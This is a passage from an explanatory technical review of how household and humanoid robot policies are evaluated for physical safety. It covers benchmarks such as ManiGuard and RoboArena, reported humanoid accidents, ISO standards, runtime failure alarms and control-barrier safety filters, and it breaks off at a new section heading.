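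The search also depends on the evaluator's foresight, because someone has to decide what it may vary. *RedVLA* looked for accidents with one added object because its developers thought of knives and cups. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025) proposes that people and robots challenge the assumptions behind a shared task together, which may broaden the list of things to vary. The list will still be incomplete, so testers should also reserve some of their test episodes for random samples from ordinary homes. If a danger occurs once in 1,000 episodes, 3,000 random ones have a 95% chance of including it, even if nobody has thought of it before, though an evaluator still has to recognise it.

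## Does a robot that passed evaluation stay safe in use?

An evaluator who watches a random episode is unlikely to record a danger unless asked about it, so a robot can pass an evaluation that never measured danger. It can also pass a good evaluation and then work under different conditions. In use, the kitchen robot encounters objects and room layouts that weren't in its tests. People walk about, lean in, push it and phrase instructions in their own way. Its parts wear out, and small errors can add up over hours of continuous work. An unchanged policy will do more harm if people are within the arm's reach more often than in the tests.

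### What evaluators had to judge

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), people at seven universities compared general-purpose policies on physical Franka arms. Each evaluator chose a scene and a task, then ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, without knowing which policy was which. They scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, stated which one they preferred, and wrote down why. They could base their preference on any criteria, and none of the questions was about danger.

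In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator preferred a policy that scored no higher on progress than the other. This figure doesn't measure how often people put safety before success. Atreya and colleagues print the reasons from seven comparisons with equal scores, and none mentions danger. Evaluators mostly liked policies that succeeded at the first attempt and moved quickly and decisively. A robot that slows down near a person could lose such a comparison, much as the robot that froze lost viewers' confidence in Violette and colleagues' experiment.

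Before the comparisons begin, a specially trained evaluator tries out each new policy and can intervene quickly if it is about to damage the robot. Evaluators also described some dangers in their written reasons. A language model's summary of the comments on the strongest policy lists collisions with cabinets and shelves among the common failures. The policy also did worse in dim light and moved when told to do nothing. But the summary doesn't give the number of these failures, so a developer can't calculate a collision rate from it.

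A ranking can also hide a weakness that matters only in a few situations. Atreya and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for tasks of different difficulty. In their version, the probability that policy A beats policy B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_t \nu_t\, \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\big[1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\big].$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the share of tasks in group $t$, $\tau_t$ is their difficulty, $\theta$ is a policy's general ability, and $\psi$ is its particular strength or weakness in that group. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns each sum into a probability of solving the task. A wins when it solves a task that B doesn't.

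Suppose a person is within reach in 1% of tasks. Policy A solves 90% of the other tasks but always fails when a person is near. Policy B solves 80% of the other tasks and always succeeds when a person is near. A wins 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 17.8% of comparisons, while B wins 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.01 ≈ 8.9%. The fitted values of $\psi$ might show A's weakness, but the final ranking uses only $\theta$. The algorithm also doesn't label the groups it finds, so someone would have to work out that one of them consists of tasks with people nearby.

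However, the policy rankings were more accurate when evaluators chose their own scenes than when a conventional test used 17 fixed tasks. The researchers measured accuracy against a reference ranking, which they got by running all seven policies on every task, 4,284 runs in total. So a test in a few standard scenes does not reliably show even which policy will complete more tasks elsewhere.

### Safe because it does nothing

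Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, measured safety separately from success. They built 200 household tasks for a simulated Franka arm, such as taking a dish from a crowded table or putting an object into a drawer. A program checks written safety rules at every step. The rules use temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Two typical ones are

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{dropped} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\,\text{lifted}\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{closed}.$$

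The first rule means that the robot must never ($\mathbf{G}\,\neg$) drop the object. The second means that it must not lift the jar until it has closed it. The $\mathbf{W}$ stands for "weak until", which doesn't require the robot to ever close the jar, so a robot that never moves obeys both rules.

Three VLAs that had not trained on these tasks seemed fairly safe, since they broke no rule in 78% to 83% of runs. But they completed at most 1.8% of the tasks. In half to four fifths of the seemingly safe runs, the arm never touched an object that mattered for the task. Peng and colleagues therefore split the rate of violations into two parts:

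$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{contact}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{contact}),$$

where "contact" means that the arm has touched a relevant object. They then fine-tuned the VLAs on demonstrations of the tasks. For $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, the results were:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| touches a relevant object | 41% | 84% |
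| breaks a rule, if it has touched one | 54% | 21% |
| breaks a rule, all runs | 22.3% | 17.5% |

The other two VLAs also broke rules less often once they had touched something. But they touched things so much more often that their overall violation rates went up, from 16.7% to 23.8% for $\pi_0$ and from 16.8% to 37.3% for SmolVLA. A developer can use the rate after contact to judge whether a policy handles objects more safely, but a person who shares a kitchen with the robot will care more about the overall rate, which can rise as the robot becomes more useful.

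The fine-tuning used 40 demonstrations per task. A motion planner or a person steering the simulated arm could produce them, and a program kept only those that completed the task without breaking a rule. Safe completion rose from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%, depending on the VLA. This improvement is evidence about training on safe examples, not about learning from human preferences. Between 6% and 21% of the successful runs still broke a rule. The fine-tuned $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ completed almost the same share of tasks (32.0% and 31.8%), so a buyer who compared only their success rates would miss that $\pi_0$ broke rules in 23.8% of runs and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 17.5%.

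More demonstrations of the same kind helped only on some tasks. On crowded tables, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed more tasks as the number of demonstrations grew from 8 to 40 per task, and it never broke a rule. On drawer tasks, safe completion stayed near zero. Peng and colleagues suspect that drawer tasks require demonstrations of near-failures and recoveries. This is plausible because their filter keeps only runs without a violation, so the policy has few examples of what to do when an object starts to topple.

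### When almost any movement counts as unsafe

ManiGuard's rules concern jars, drawers and crockery, not people. In *RoboShackles*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies recognise dangers to people. They used an image generator to add hazards to images from recordings of real robot arms. In one type of image, a knife replaced the object that the arm was about to grasp, and a human hand appeared where the arm would put it down. Others showed a pot full of oil on a gas stove, a plugged-in appliance next to a full sink, or an object near the edge of a table. The researchers gave these images and an instruction to thirteen policies and examined the actions the policies predicted. No robot carried out the actions, so the tests put nobody at risk.

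By Yin and colleagues' criterion, ten of the policies acted unsafely in every case, and the other three did so in 95.7% to 99.9% of cases. But a prediction counts as safe only if the first six numbers that describe the movement all stay below 0.01 in absolute value at every predicted step, so pulling the knife away from the hand counts as unsafe, just as pushing it into the hand does. A policy trained on demonstrations of robots at work will nearly always move, so it would probably get a similar score on harmless images. The test shows that these policies don't stop when they see a hazard, but it doesn't measure how often they would injure someone.

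Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned one of the policies, World Guidance, on 6,000 hazardous clips, for which the correct action was to stand still, and 6,000 ordinary demonstrations. Its unsafe rate dropped from 98.92% to 9.67%, with the lowest rate for images with a knife and a hand (0.5%) and the highest for those with objects that might fall (18%). Its success rate on ordinary simulated tasks also fell, from 73.7% to 64.1% in one set and from 46.9% to 43.8% in another.

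The drop to 9.67% may partly be an artefact. All the hazardous training clips started from an edited image, while the ordinary demonstrations were original recordings. The policy could have learned to stop whenever an image shows traces of editing, and it would still do well in the test because the test images came from the same generator. This would be the reward confusion problem from the grid worlds, with editing traces in place of calm water. Edited images without a hazard, such as one with a spoon instead of the knife, would help show whether the policy is reacting to the hazard or to the editing.

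Even a policy that reliably stops would not always be safe. If the sink is already overflowing next to the plugged-in appliance, someone has to turn off the tap. Yin and colleagues plan to collect examples of resolving a hazard instead of just staying still.

### New colours, rooms and wordings

To test whether safe behaviour persists when conditions change, Peng and colleagues made four altered versions of each task, keeping the safety rules the same. They recoloured the target object, moved the objects on the table, put the same table in a different room, or rephrased the instruction.

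Each VLA was sensitive to different changes. $\pi_{0.5}$ lost most safe completions when the room or the colour of the target changed. $\pi_0$ was affected mainly when the position of the objects or the room changed. SmolVLA completed only 7.5% of tasks safely to begin with, and rephrasing the instruction with simple synonyms reduced this almost to zero. A developer who tests one kind of change will therefore learn little about the others. The violation rate alone would also be misleading, because a robot that can no longer follow its instruction may stop touching things and seem safer.

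Changes in appearance can also alter which policy is best. Yin and colleagues report results from SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tests that comes in two versions. One imitates the look of a real test scene, and the other averages over different backgrounds, lighting and distracting objects:

| Policy | Success, scene like the real one | Success, averaged over altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| World Guidance | 73.7% | 54.9% |
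| $\pi_0$-FAST | 61.9% | 59.0% |
| $\pi_0$ | 58.8% | 54.8% |
| GR00T-N1 | 45.0% | 51.5% |
| OpenVLA | 32.7% | 39.8% |

World Guidance leads by almost 12 percentage points in the first version but comes second in the other. These figures measure only success, and so do the figures for the two sharpest drops on physical arms so far, which followed a change in table height and a reorganisation of the laboratory.

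An owner might try to make a robot safer by adding a warning to the instruction. Peng and colleagues trained separate versions of three VLAs with the safety rule written into the instruction in plain English. This helped all three in the jar tasks. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the share of runs with contact that had no violation rose from 61% to 74% in those tasks, but fell from 70% to 62% in tasks with stacked dishes and boxes. The stack figures come from at most 84 runs each, so the drop could be chance, but the results give no reason to rely on a warning. A warning may have even less effect on a robot that, unlike these VLAs, was not trained with one.

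### Long runs and worn parts

Li and colleagues point out that one mistake in perception can spread through a long sequence of actions. The ManiGuard demonstrations average about 1,450 frames. The policies carry out eight actions before they look again, so a run of that length involves about 180 decisions. If each decision has an independent 99.9% chance of not causing a violation, the whole run has a chance of only

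$$0.999^{180} \approx 0.84.$$

For 99% of runs to be free of violations, a decision could cause one only about once in 18,000 times.

In practice, errors are not independent. A policy that imitates good demonstrations has practised only the situations that occur in them. After an error, the robot is in a less familiar situation and more likely to make another. In the worst case, it never recovers. If it leaves familiar situations with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, the expected number of steps it spends in unfamiliar ones during a run of $T$ steps is

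$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2},$$

as long as $\varepsilon T$ is small. With $\varepsilon$ = 1 in 10,000, this comes to half a step in a run of 100 steps and about 50 steps in a run of 1,000. A task that is ten times as long thus leads to a hundred times as many steps in unfamiliar situations. Real policies do sometimes recover. The strongest policy in RoboArena often tried again after it missed an object, although it also frequently froze.

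Evaluations can hide errors that build up from one task to the next, because the scene is reset in between. RoboArena's evaluators arranged the scene before each comparison. In ManiGuard, a program checks the starting position and rearranges the objects if they already break a rule, so that a policy isn't penalized for a hazard it didn't cause. But a household robot has to work with whatever it left behind in earlier tasks. If it left a glass overhanging the shelf in one of every 200 tasks and did 40 tasks a day, it would leave one there every five days on average. Unless someone moved the glass, the robot would then have to reach past it.

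None of these evaluations tested the effect of wear, which can matter even if the policy, the kitchen and the instruction stay the same. To hold a glass of mass $m$ between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least

$$F = \frac{m g}{2 \mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient of the finger pads and $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a 300-gram glass and new pads with a $\mu$ of 0.5, this is 2.9 newtons. If wear or grease lowers $\mu$ to 0.3, it is 4.9 newtons. A robot that has learned to press with 4 newtons will hold the glass when it is new and drop it later. Testers could fit worn pads on purpose and repeat part of the evaluation, which would be much cheaper than waiting for a robot to age.

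### Do simulated and real trials agree?

Testing every change on physical robots would be slow and could cause accidents, so developers would like to rely on simulators. To check how far they can, Peng and colleagues tested the three best fine-tuned policies on two kinds of task, each in its original and an altered version. They ran each of the twelve combinations 30 times in the simulator and 30 times on a physical Franka arm.

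Across the twelve combinations, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe completion, but only 0.09 for the rate of violations. The simulator and the physical trials also ranked the three policies in the same order by safe completion in every setting. A developer could therefore use the simulator to choose the policy most likely to finish a task safely, but not to predict how often it will break a rule in a real kitchen.

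Twelve combinations are too few to conclude that simulated and real violations are unrelated. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval is about −0.5 to 0.6 for the correlation of 0.09, and 0.7 to almost 1 for the correlation of 0.91. Each measured rate is also uncertain. If a policy breaks a rule in 20% of cases, the rate measured in 30 trials will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. The physical scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, and a person judged violations on the real robot, while a program judged them in the simulator. Better matching might improve the agreement.

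The simulator did reproduce some types of accidents. Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 sometimes knocked an object over before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the physical arm. This suggests that testers can use a simulator to find out what may go wrong, then measure how often it does on a physical robot.

### When people come too close

Several humanoid robots hit bystanders or their operators in 2026. As far as reporters could establish, most were performing in rehearsed shows or being controlled by a person, so the incidents are not evidence about training on human feedback. They do show which situations a test can leave out.

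One such situation is a child moving towards the robot. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that the boy in Xinjiang had leaned in close when the spinning kick hit him. Shows of this kind use programmed movements, and the robot, a Unitree G1, is poor at noticing and avoiding sudden changes around it. The staff were not a reliable safeguard either. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, citing the newspaper Shanghai Daily, reports that the boy's mother complained that they reacted slowly. Earlier, in March, a Unitree robot at a show in Shaanxi had itself approached the audience with swinging arms and struck a boy in the face as it spun round, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo*.

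A rehearsal may also omit falls. Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026) reports that early in the year, a G1 lost its balance in front of spectators and hit a man in the face with its limbs, making him bleed. Someone on X blamed a policy that had learned to stand up by any means through reinforcement learning. Nobody has confirmed this, but such a mistake would be easy to make in training. If the reward counts only how quickly the robot gets up, and nobody is next to it in the simulator, training does not penalize wild kicks. At a school sports day in Xinjiang, a robot fell during a martial arts routine as children ran onto the field, and Mint reports that it then seemed to go on kicking. A distance that keeps people safe from a standing robot's kicks may not be enough once the robot has fallen.

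People may also push a robot. Adevărul reports that a customer pushed a humanoid robot in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. The robot then moved towards him and made what looked like kicks until employees stopped it. The video doesn't show whether the robot was running its own program, reacting to the push or following remote commands from a person.

Remote control doesn't prevent such incidents. In September, a humanoid kicked the engineer who was operating it while standing next to it, according to Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns*. He had to pick up his controller again to regain control. Neither the developers nor the authorities have announced a cause.

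These reports can't provide an accident rate, because they don't include the number of shows that went well, and a kick is more likely to spread online than an uneventful dance. They are more useful as a list of things to test. Engineers can place a child-sized dummy within reach of a spinning kick, make the robot fall next to it, or push the robot from behind.

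## What protects people from hazards that no evaluator foresaw?

Engineers can't stage an accident that nobody has thought of. They know to test a kicking robot next to a child-sized dummy because a robot has already kicked a child. Some protections reduce harm even from hazards that nobody foresaw. A weak motor, for example, limits how hard an arm can push, whatever made it move. Other protections need more foresight, because somebody has to define danger or list particular hazards in advance.

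### Limits on force, speed and mass

When a robot arm hits a person's hand, the flesh compresses like a spring. Setting the energy of the impact, $mv^2/2$, equal to the energy of the compressed spring, $F^2/2k$, gives the peak force:

$$F = v\sqrt{k\,m}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{m_{\text{arm}}} + \frac{1}{m_{\text{hand}}}.$$

Here $v$ is the speed at contact and $k$ the stiffness of the flesh. Suppose the moving part of the arm has a mass of 5 kg, the hand has a mass of 0.6 kg, and $k$ is 75,000 newtons per metre:

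| Situation | At 1 m/s | At 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| the hand can move away | 200 N | 50 N |
| the hand is against the cupboard | 612 N | 153 N |

A hand against the cupboard behaves as if it were infinitely heavy, so $m$ rises from 0.54 to 5 kg. Halving the arm's mass would reduce the force on this hand by 29%, but the force on a free hand by only 5%. Halving the speed halves the force in both cases, and soft padding reduces it by lowering $k$. The formula covers only the first impact. If the motor then keeps pushing on a trapped hand, the motor's force limit matters more.

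These limits work even if the robot has misunderstood its instruction or entered a situation that no clip contained. But they reduce only some kinds of harm. A push of 10 newtons is harmless through a padded fingertip with an area of one square centimetre, but the same push through one square millimetre of a knife's edge produces 100 times the pressure. A robot can also spill hot oil while staying within the limits.

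Limits on the motors don't make a fall harmless either, because the energy comes from gravity. A 35 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the floor can release up to 240 joules when it falls, which is 24 times the kinetic energy of a 5 kg arm moving at two metres per second.

### What the safety standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main international safety standards for robots. In February 2025 it released a new edition of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the design of the robot itself, and Part 2 covers complete installations, such as an arm with its gripper in a factory cell (ISO, 2025). The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), and added requirements for robots that share a workspace with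 people. Both parts exclude consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, so neither applies to the kitchen robot.

The 2014 standard ISO 13482 covers household robots. By June 2026, a final draft of its replacement was in ISO's approval phase. The draft accounts for physical contact between people and service robots.

Humanoids need their own rules because a robot that balances on two legs may fall on someone if its power is cut, which is the usual way to make a machine safe. ISO is developing a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

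In June 2026, ISO still listed the standard as a committee draft. It applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. Even after publication, it would therefore not cover a martial-arts show in front of children. Within its scope, the draft deals with intended use and with misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable by the manufacturer", so it also depends on foresight.

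Humanoid production is moving faster than safety standards. China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The mandatory standard that China's industry ministry proposed late that year would require a user's explicit consent before intimate physical contact. The other rules in the news report concern emotional dependence, privacy and accountability, and none limits force or speed. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

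### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

A robot can also raise an alarm when its situation no longer resembles the ones in which it has succeeded, even if nobody has specified what might go wrong. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) presents such an alarm for policies that imitate demonstrations. The alarm, called FIPER, combines two scores.

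The first score measures how unfamiliar the camera images and joint positions are. It uses two neural networks. The first has random, fixed parameters, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs, but only on observations from successful runs. The score is the difference between their outputs, which is small for observations similar to those from successful runs and grows for unfamiliar ones.

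The second score measures how uncertain the policy is about its next movement. FIPER samples many possible movements from the policy for the same observation and calculates their entropy, which is low when the movements form a few tight clusters and high when they scatter widely. A simple measure of spread would also flag uncertainty when half the movements pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, though the policy may still be doing well because either route works.

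FIPER adds up each score over a short recent window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds using only successful runs, 50 for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two physical ones. In the physical tasks, one robot folded a rope into a pretzel and another pushed a chair to a target. To cause failures, the researchers changed the sizes of objects, their positions or the way the rope bent.

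The results depended heavily on how they calculated the thresholds:

| Threshold | Failures predicted | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| band around the average successful run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |

The last column gives the time as a share of the longest permitted run. For a task with a one-minute limit, the most sensitive version warns after 18 seconds on average. That leaves 42 seconds before the task officially fails, but the robot may already have hit something by then. "Failure" here means an unfinished task, so the 91% doesn't measure how many injuries the alarm would predict.

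False alarms are a serious problem when failures are uncommon. If a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 tasks, the most sensitive version warns of about 46 of these failures but also interrupts about 330 successful runs, so only one alarm in eight is real. A robot that does 40 tasks a day would raise about 14 false alarms daily, and its owner might soon switch the alarm off. If the same rates held for a danger that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, the robot would raise about 3,800 false alarms for each correct one.

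Römer and colleagues prove that, for the second and third kinds of threshold, the probability of a false alarm in a new successful run stays below a limit that the engineer chooses, as long as the run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Averaged over limits from 1% to 10%, the measured false-alarm rates were 13% and 16%. They probably exceeded the limits because the test also included successful runs in altered conditions. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, because limiting those would require examples of failure, which the method deliberately avoids using.

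An alarm of this kind also misses dangers that look ordinary. If demonstrators often left glasses near the edge of the shelf, an overhanging glass looks familiar and the policy has little uncertainty about its next movement. In the *RedVLA* scenes, a knife on top of a cup would look unfamiliar, but if the policy had little uncertainty about reaching for the cup, only one of the two scores would be high. For cases where a failure could endanger people, Römer and colleagues suggest an alarm that goes off when either score is too high. With constant thresholds, this version caught 93% of failures but gave a false alarm in 57% of successful runs.

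### How a safety filter works

An alarm still leaves open what the robot should do next. A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces it if necessary. The most common kind uses a control barrier function, written $h(x)$, where $x$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The engineer chooses $h$ so that it is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then permits only actions that satisfy

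$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from danger, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Close to danger it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys this condition therefore stays in safe states. For a computer that acts in steps, the equivalent rule is

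$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_t.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, $h$ can lose at most a tenth of its value per step. If $h$ starts at 20 cm, it is still at least 2.4 cm after 20 steps.

Many actions may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the permitted action $\tilde a$ that is closest to the policy's proposal $a$:

$$\min_{\tilde a}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde a - a\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x, \tilde a) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

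If the proposal is already permitted, nothing changes.

Take an arm that moves straight towards a person at speed $v$ and can brake at no more than $b$ = 5 metres per second squared. It might seem natural to use the distance $d$ to the person as $h$. But an arm 5 cm away at one metre per second has a positive distance and can't avoid the collision, because it needs 10 cm to stop. The function has to subtract the stopping distance:

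$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

If the arm accelerates at $a$ (a negative $a$ means braking), $h$ changes at the rate $-v - va/b$. Inserting this into the condition and solving for $a$ gives

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $\alpha$ = 2 per second and a speed of one metre per second, the filter permits the following:

| Distance to the person | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
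|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.9 m | +4 m/s² |
| 0.6 m | 0.5 m | 0 |
| 0.3 m | 0.2 m | −3 m/s² |
| 0.1 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the policy commands the arm to speed up at 0.3 metres, the filter makes it brake at 3 metres per second squared instead. At 0.1 metres, the filter makes the arm brake as hard as it can. The filter does this whatever caused the approach, so it also stops movements that no evaluator predicted.

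But the result is accurate only if the numbers that go into it are. If a heavy pan reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the arm needs 12.5 cm to stop and will hit a person standing 10 cm away. The formula also assumes that the person stands still. A child running towards the arm at 2 metres per second covers 40 cm in the 0.2 seconds the arm needs to stop.

### Who decides what counts as danger?

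In the arm example, danger means contact with a person. Somebody has to choose that definition, and a sensor or a model has to detect the person. An $h$ written by hand usually measures the distance to obstacles. People can also label images as safe or unsafe and train a classifier whose score replaces $h$. The classifier that Saunders and colleagues trained to block actions in Atari games was similar, and it failed in places that the labelled frames didn't cover.

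*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the need to name obstacles. Its filter, KNOWS, treats every object as an obstacle except the one the robot is reaching for. To identify that object, KNOWS uses the VLA's attention heads, small components that weight the parts of an image by their relevance to the next output. Park and colleagues found one head whose weights fall mainly on the robot's current target. If no object is clearly the most likely target, KNOWS treats the whole scene as obstacles.

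Reading the attention takes less than a millisecond, so KNOWS can update every obstacle's position 20 times a second. Earlier filters relied on a slow vision-language model and located obstacles only once, at the start. Park and colleagues imitated these with a version that received the obstacle's exact starting position from the simulator. Averaged over four sets of simulated tasks, the share of episodes with a collision was:

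| Obstacle | No filter | Located once | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| still, close to the target | 88% | 18% | 24% |
| still, in the arm's path | 77% | 24% | 31% |
| moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

The filter that updates constantly is far better with moving obstacles and slightly worse with stationary ones. But a collision in one out of four episodes would be unacceptable near people. Collisions happen partly because KNOWS protects only the gripper, so the elbow and upper arm can still hit things. The camera can also misjudge an object's shape, and Park and colleagues describe their version of $h$ as a practical margin rather than a formal proof that no collision will occur.

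The filter's exception for the target creates another gap. If the policy mistakes a reusable thermos for rubbish, its attention is on the thermos, and the filter lets the gripper close on it. The filter would also exempt a child's hand if the policy's attention were on the hand. Monitoring attention could at least give warning of some failures. In 80 recorded episodes, Park and colleagues measured how strongly the policy's attention concentrated on the correct target early on. In a random pair of one successful and one failed episode, attention was more concentrated on the correct target in the successful one 89% of the time.

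### A model that defines danger

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, let another model judge what is dangerous. Their method works during training, and the finished robot runs without a filter. It uses reachability, a theory about which states a system can still get out of safely. Let $\ell(s)$ be the safety margin in state $s$, positive if the state is safe and negative if it isn't. Leaving out a discount factor, the value of a state is

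$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(s_t),$$

the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot acts as safely as possible from now on. For the arm 5 cm from a person at one metre per second, the current margin is positive, but even the best policy can't prevent the collision, so $V$ is negative. An engineer who uses reachability doesn't have to work out the stopping distance, because a neural network (the "safety critic") learns it from experience.

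Training then switches between two goals. Where the critic rates the policy's action as safe, the algorithm improves only task performance. Elsewhere, it changes the action only in the direction the critic rates as safer. Because the two goals are not added into one score, completed tasks cannot offset contacts. When Tayal and Nambi used the same critic as an ordinary penalty on a simulated wheeled robot, success fell from 54% to 33% and the safety cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8.

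The margin $\ell$ comes from a vision-language model. For the wheeled robot, the model answers five questions about each image on a scale from 0 to 1, with fixed weights: 5 for how close the nearest obstacle is, 4 for whether the robot is heading towards one, 5 for contact, 2 for how hidden the obstacle is, and 3 for lack of room to manoeuvre. A simple statistical fit then turns the weighted total into a margin, using one label per episode for whether anything unsafe happened.

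The weights can rank a near miss as more dangerous than a contact. A robot that touches an obstacle while moving away into open space could score 5 + 5 = 10. One that is close to an obstacle (0.8), heads straight for it (1), and has a half-hidden view and little room (0.5 each) scores 4 + 4 + 1 + 1.5 = 10.5. The questions also cover only obstacles. A larger model can propose more questions when a safe image has received a worse score than an unsafe one, but only if a recorded episode contains the danger and is labeled correctly.

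Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA, which trains a VLA under a limit on average cost. Over five simulated environments, they report that ShieldVLA had a 57% lower safety cost on average and a success rate 13 percentage points higher, where success means reaching the goal without any violation. Their results for each environment support the success figure, but the cost reductions range from 21% to 74% and average about 48%, or 55% if the costs are pooled. The improvement is substantial either way, though the success rate was only 68% even in the best environment.

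A simpler definition of danger sometimes led to safer behavior. When the critic learned only from whether a collision had occurred, the simulated Franka arm's safety cost was 1.2, compared with 3.5 when it learned from the model's graded scores. But the arm also succeeded less often, at 25% instead of 45%. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that their method needs enough experience close to danger, which is hard to get when unsafe events are very rare. So it helps least with rare hazards, which evaluators are also most likely to miss.

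### When the filter takes the robot somewhere new

A filter can create a distribution shift of its own. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Intervention-Robust VLA* on a physical Franka arm that had to put a sponge into a basket or push a drawer shut. An obstacle always blocked the direct path. An object-detection model located the obstacle, and a control barrier function kept the gripper away from it.

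Without the filter, two VLAs hit the obstacle in every run. With it, none of the 240 runs in the main test ended in a collision. By the rule of three, this puts the collision rate below about 1.3% under those conditions. But the filter often prevented the robot from finishing. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which each VLA completed the task:

| | $\pi_{0.5}$, sponge | $\pi_{0.5}$, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
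|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter (always collided) | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| filter, varied demonstrations | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| filter, demonstrations of avoidance | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The first two rows come from policies trained on 200 demonstrations of direct movements. When the filter pushed the arm sideways, $\pi_{0.5}$ was in a position that no demonstration had contained, and it rarely reached the goal. Huang and colleagues then replaced 150 of the 200 demonstrations with movements along other paths. In one version, people moved the arm in curves and to either side with no obstacle present. In the other, they moved it around an obstacle on the left, on the right or over the top. Both versions restored most of the lost performance, and the first did so without anyone having to anticipate an obstacle.

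Huang and colleagues explain this with a distance $D$ between two distributions of situations, which is 0 if they are the same and 2 if they have nothing in common. Let $D_0$ be the distance between the direct demonstrations and the situations the robot meets with the filter, and $D_1$ the distance between the varied demonstrations and those situations. If a share $\beta$ of the demonstrations is varied, the mixture has a distance of at most

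$$(1-\beta)\,D_0 + \beta\,D_1.$$

With $D_0$ = 1.6, $D_1$ = 0.8 and $\beta$ = 0.75, the distance falls from 1.6 to 1.0 or less. A retrained policy proposes different movements, so the filter intervenes in different places. The formula does not account for this change, so the experiment is better evidence.

The filter was still needed after the extra demonstrations. When the researchers switched it off, the sponge policies avoided a collision in 80% of runs after varied demonstrations and 65% after demonstrations of avoidance. With new obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%. But evaluators who approve a policy without its filter haven't seen how it behaves after the filter intervenes. They should evaluate the two together, including cases where the arm can't reach its goal and is still holding something hot or fragile.

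### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

An engineer can combine the two ideas and let the filter avoid unfamiliar states. Suppose $u$ is a score for unfamiliarity, like the first score in FIPER, and $u_{\max}$ is the highest acceptable value. The filter can then use

$$h = \min(h_{\text{distance}},\; u_{\max} - u),$$

after scaling the two terms to comparable units. This $h$ is negative if the robot is too close to something or if its situation is too strange, so the robot slows down before it enters territory that nobody has rated. The filter needs a world model to predict how each action would change $u$, and that model is itself least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

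The robot's surroundings can also change $u$. If a person in a carnival costume walks in, $u$ may jump above the limit while the arm is still, and no movement will bring it back down. The filter then needs a fallback. KNOWS commands no movement if it can't find a permitted action, which suits an arm bolted to a table better than a humanoid in mid-step. If an obstacle requires a detour through unfamiliar positions, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, a filter that forbids both the obstacle and the detour will leave the robot stuck. Varied demonstrations help here too, because they make more detours familiar.

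### Hazards from injury records

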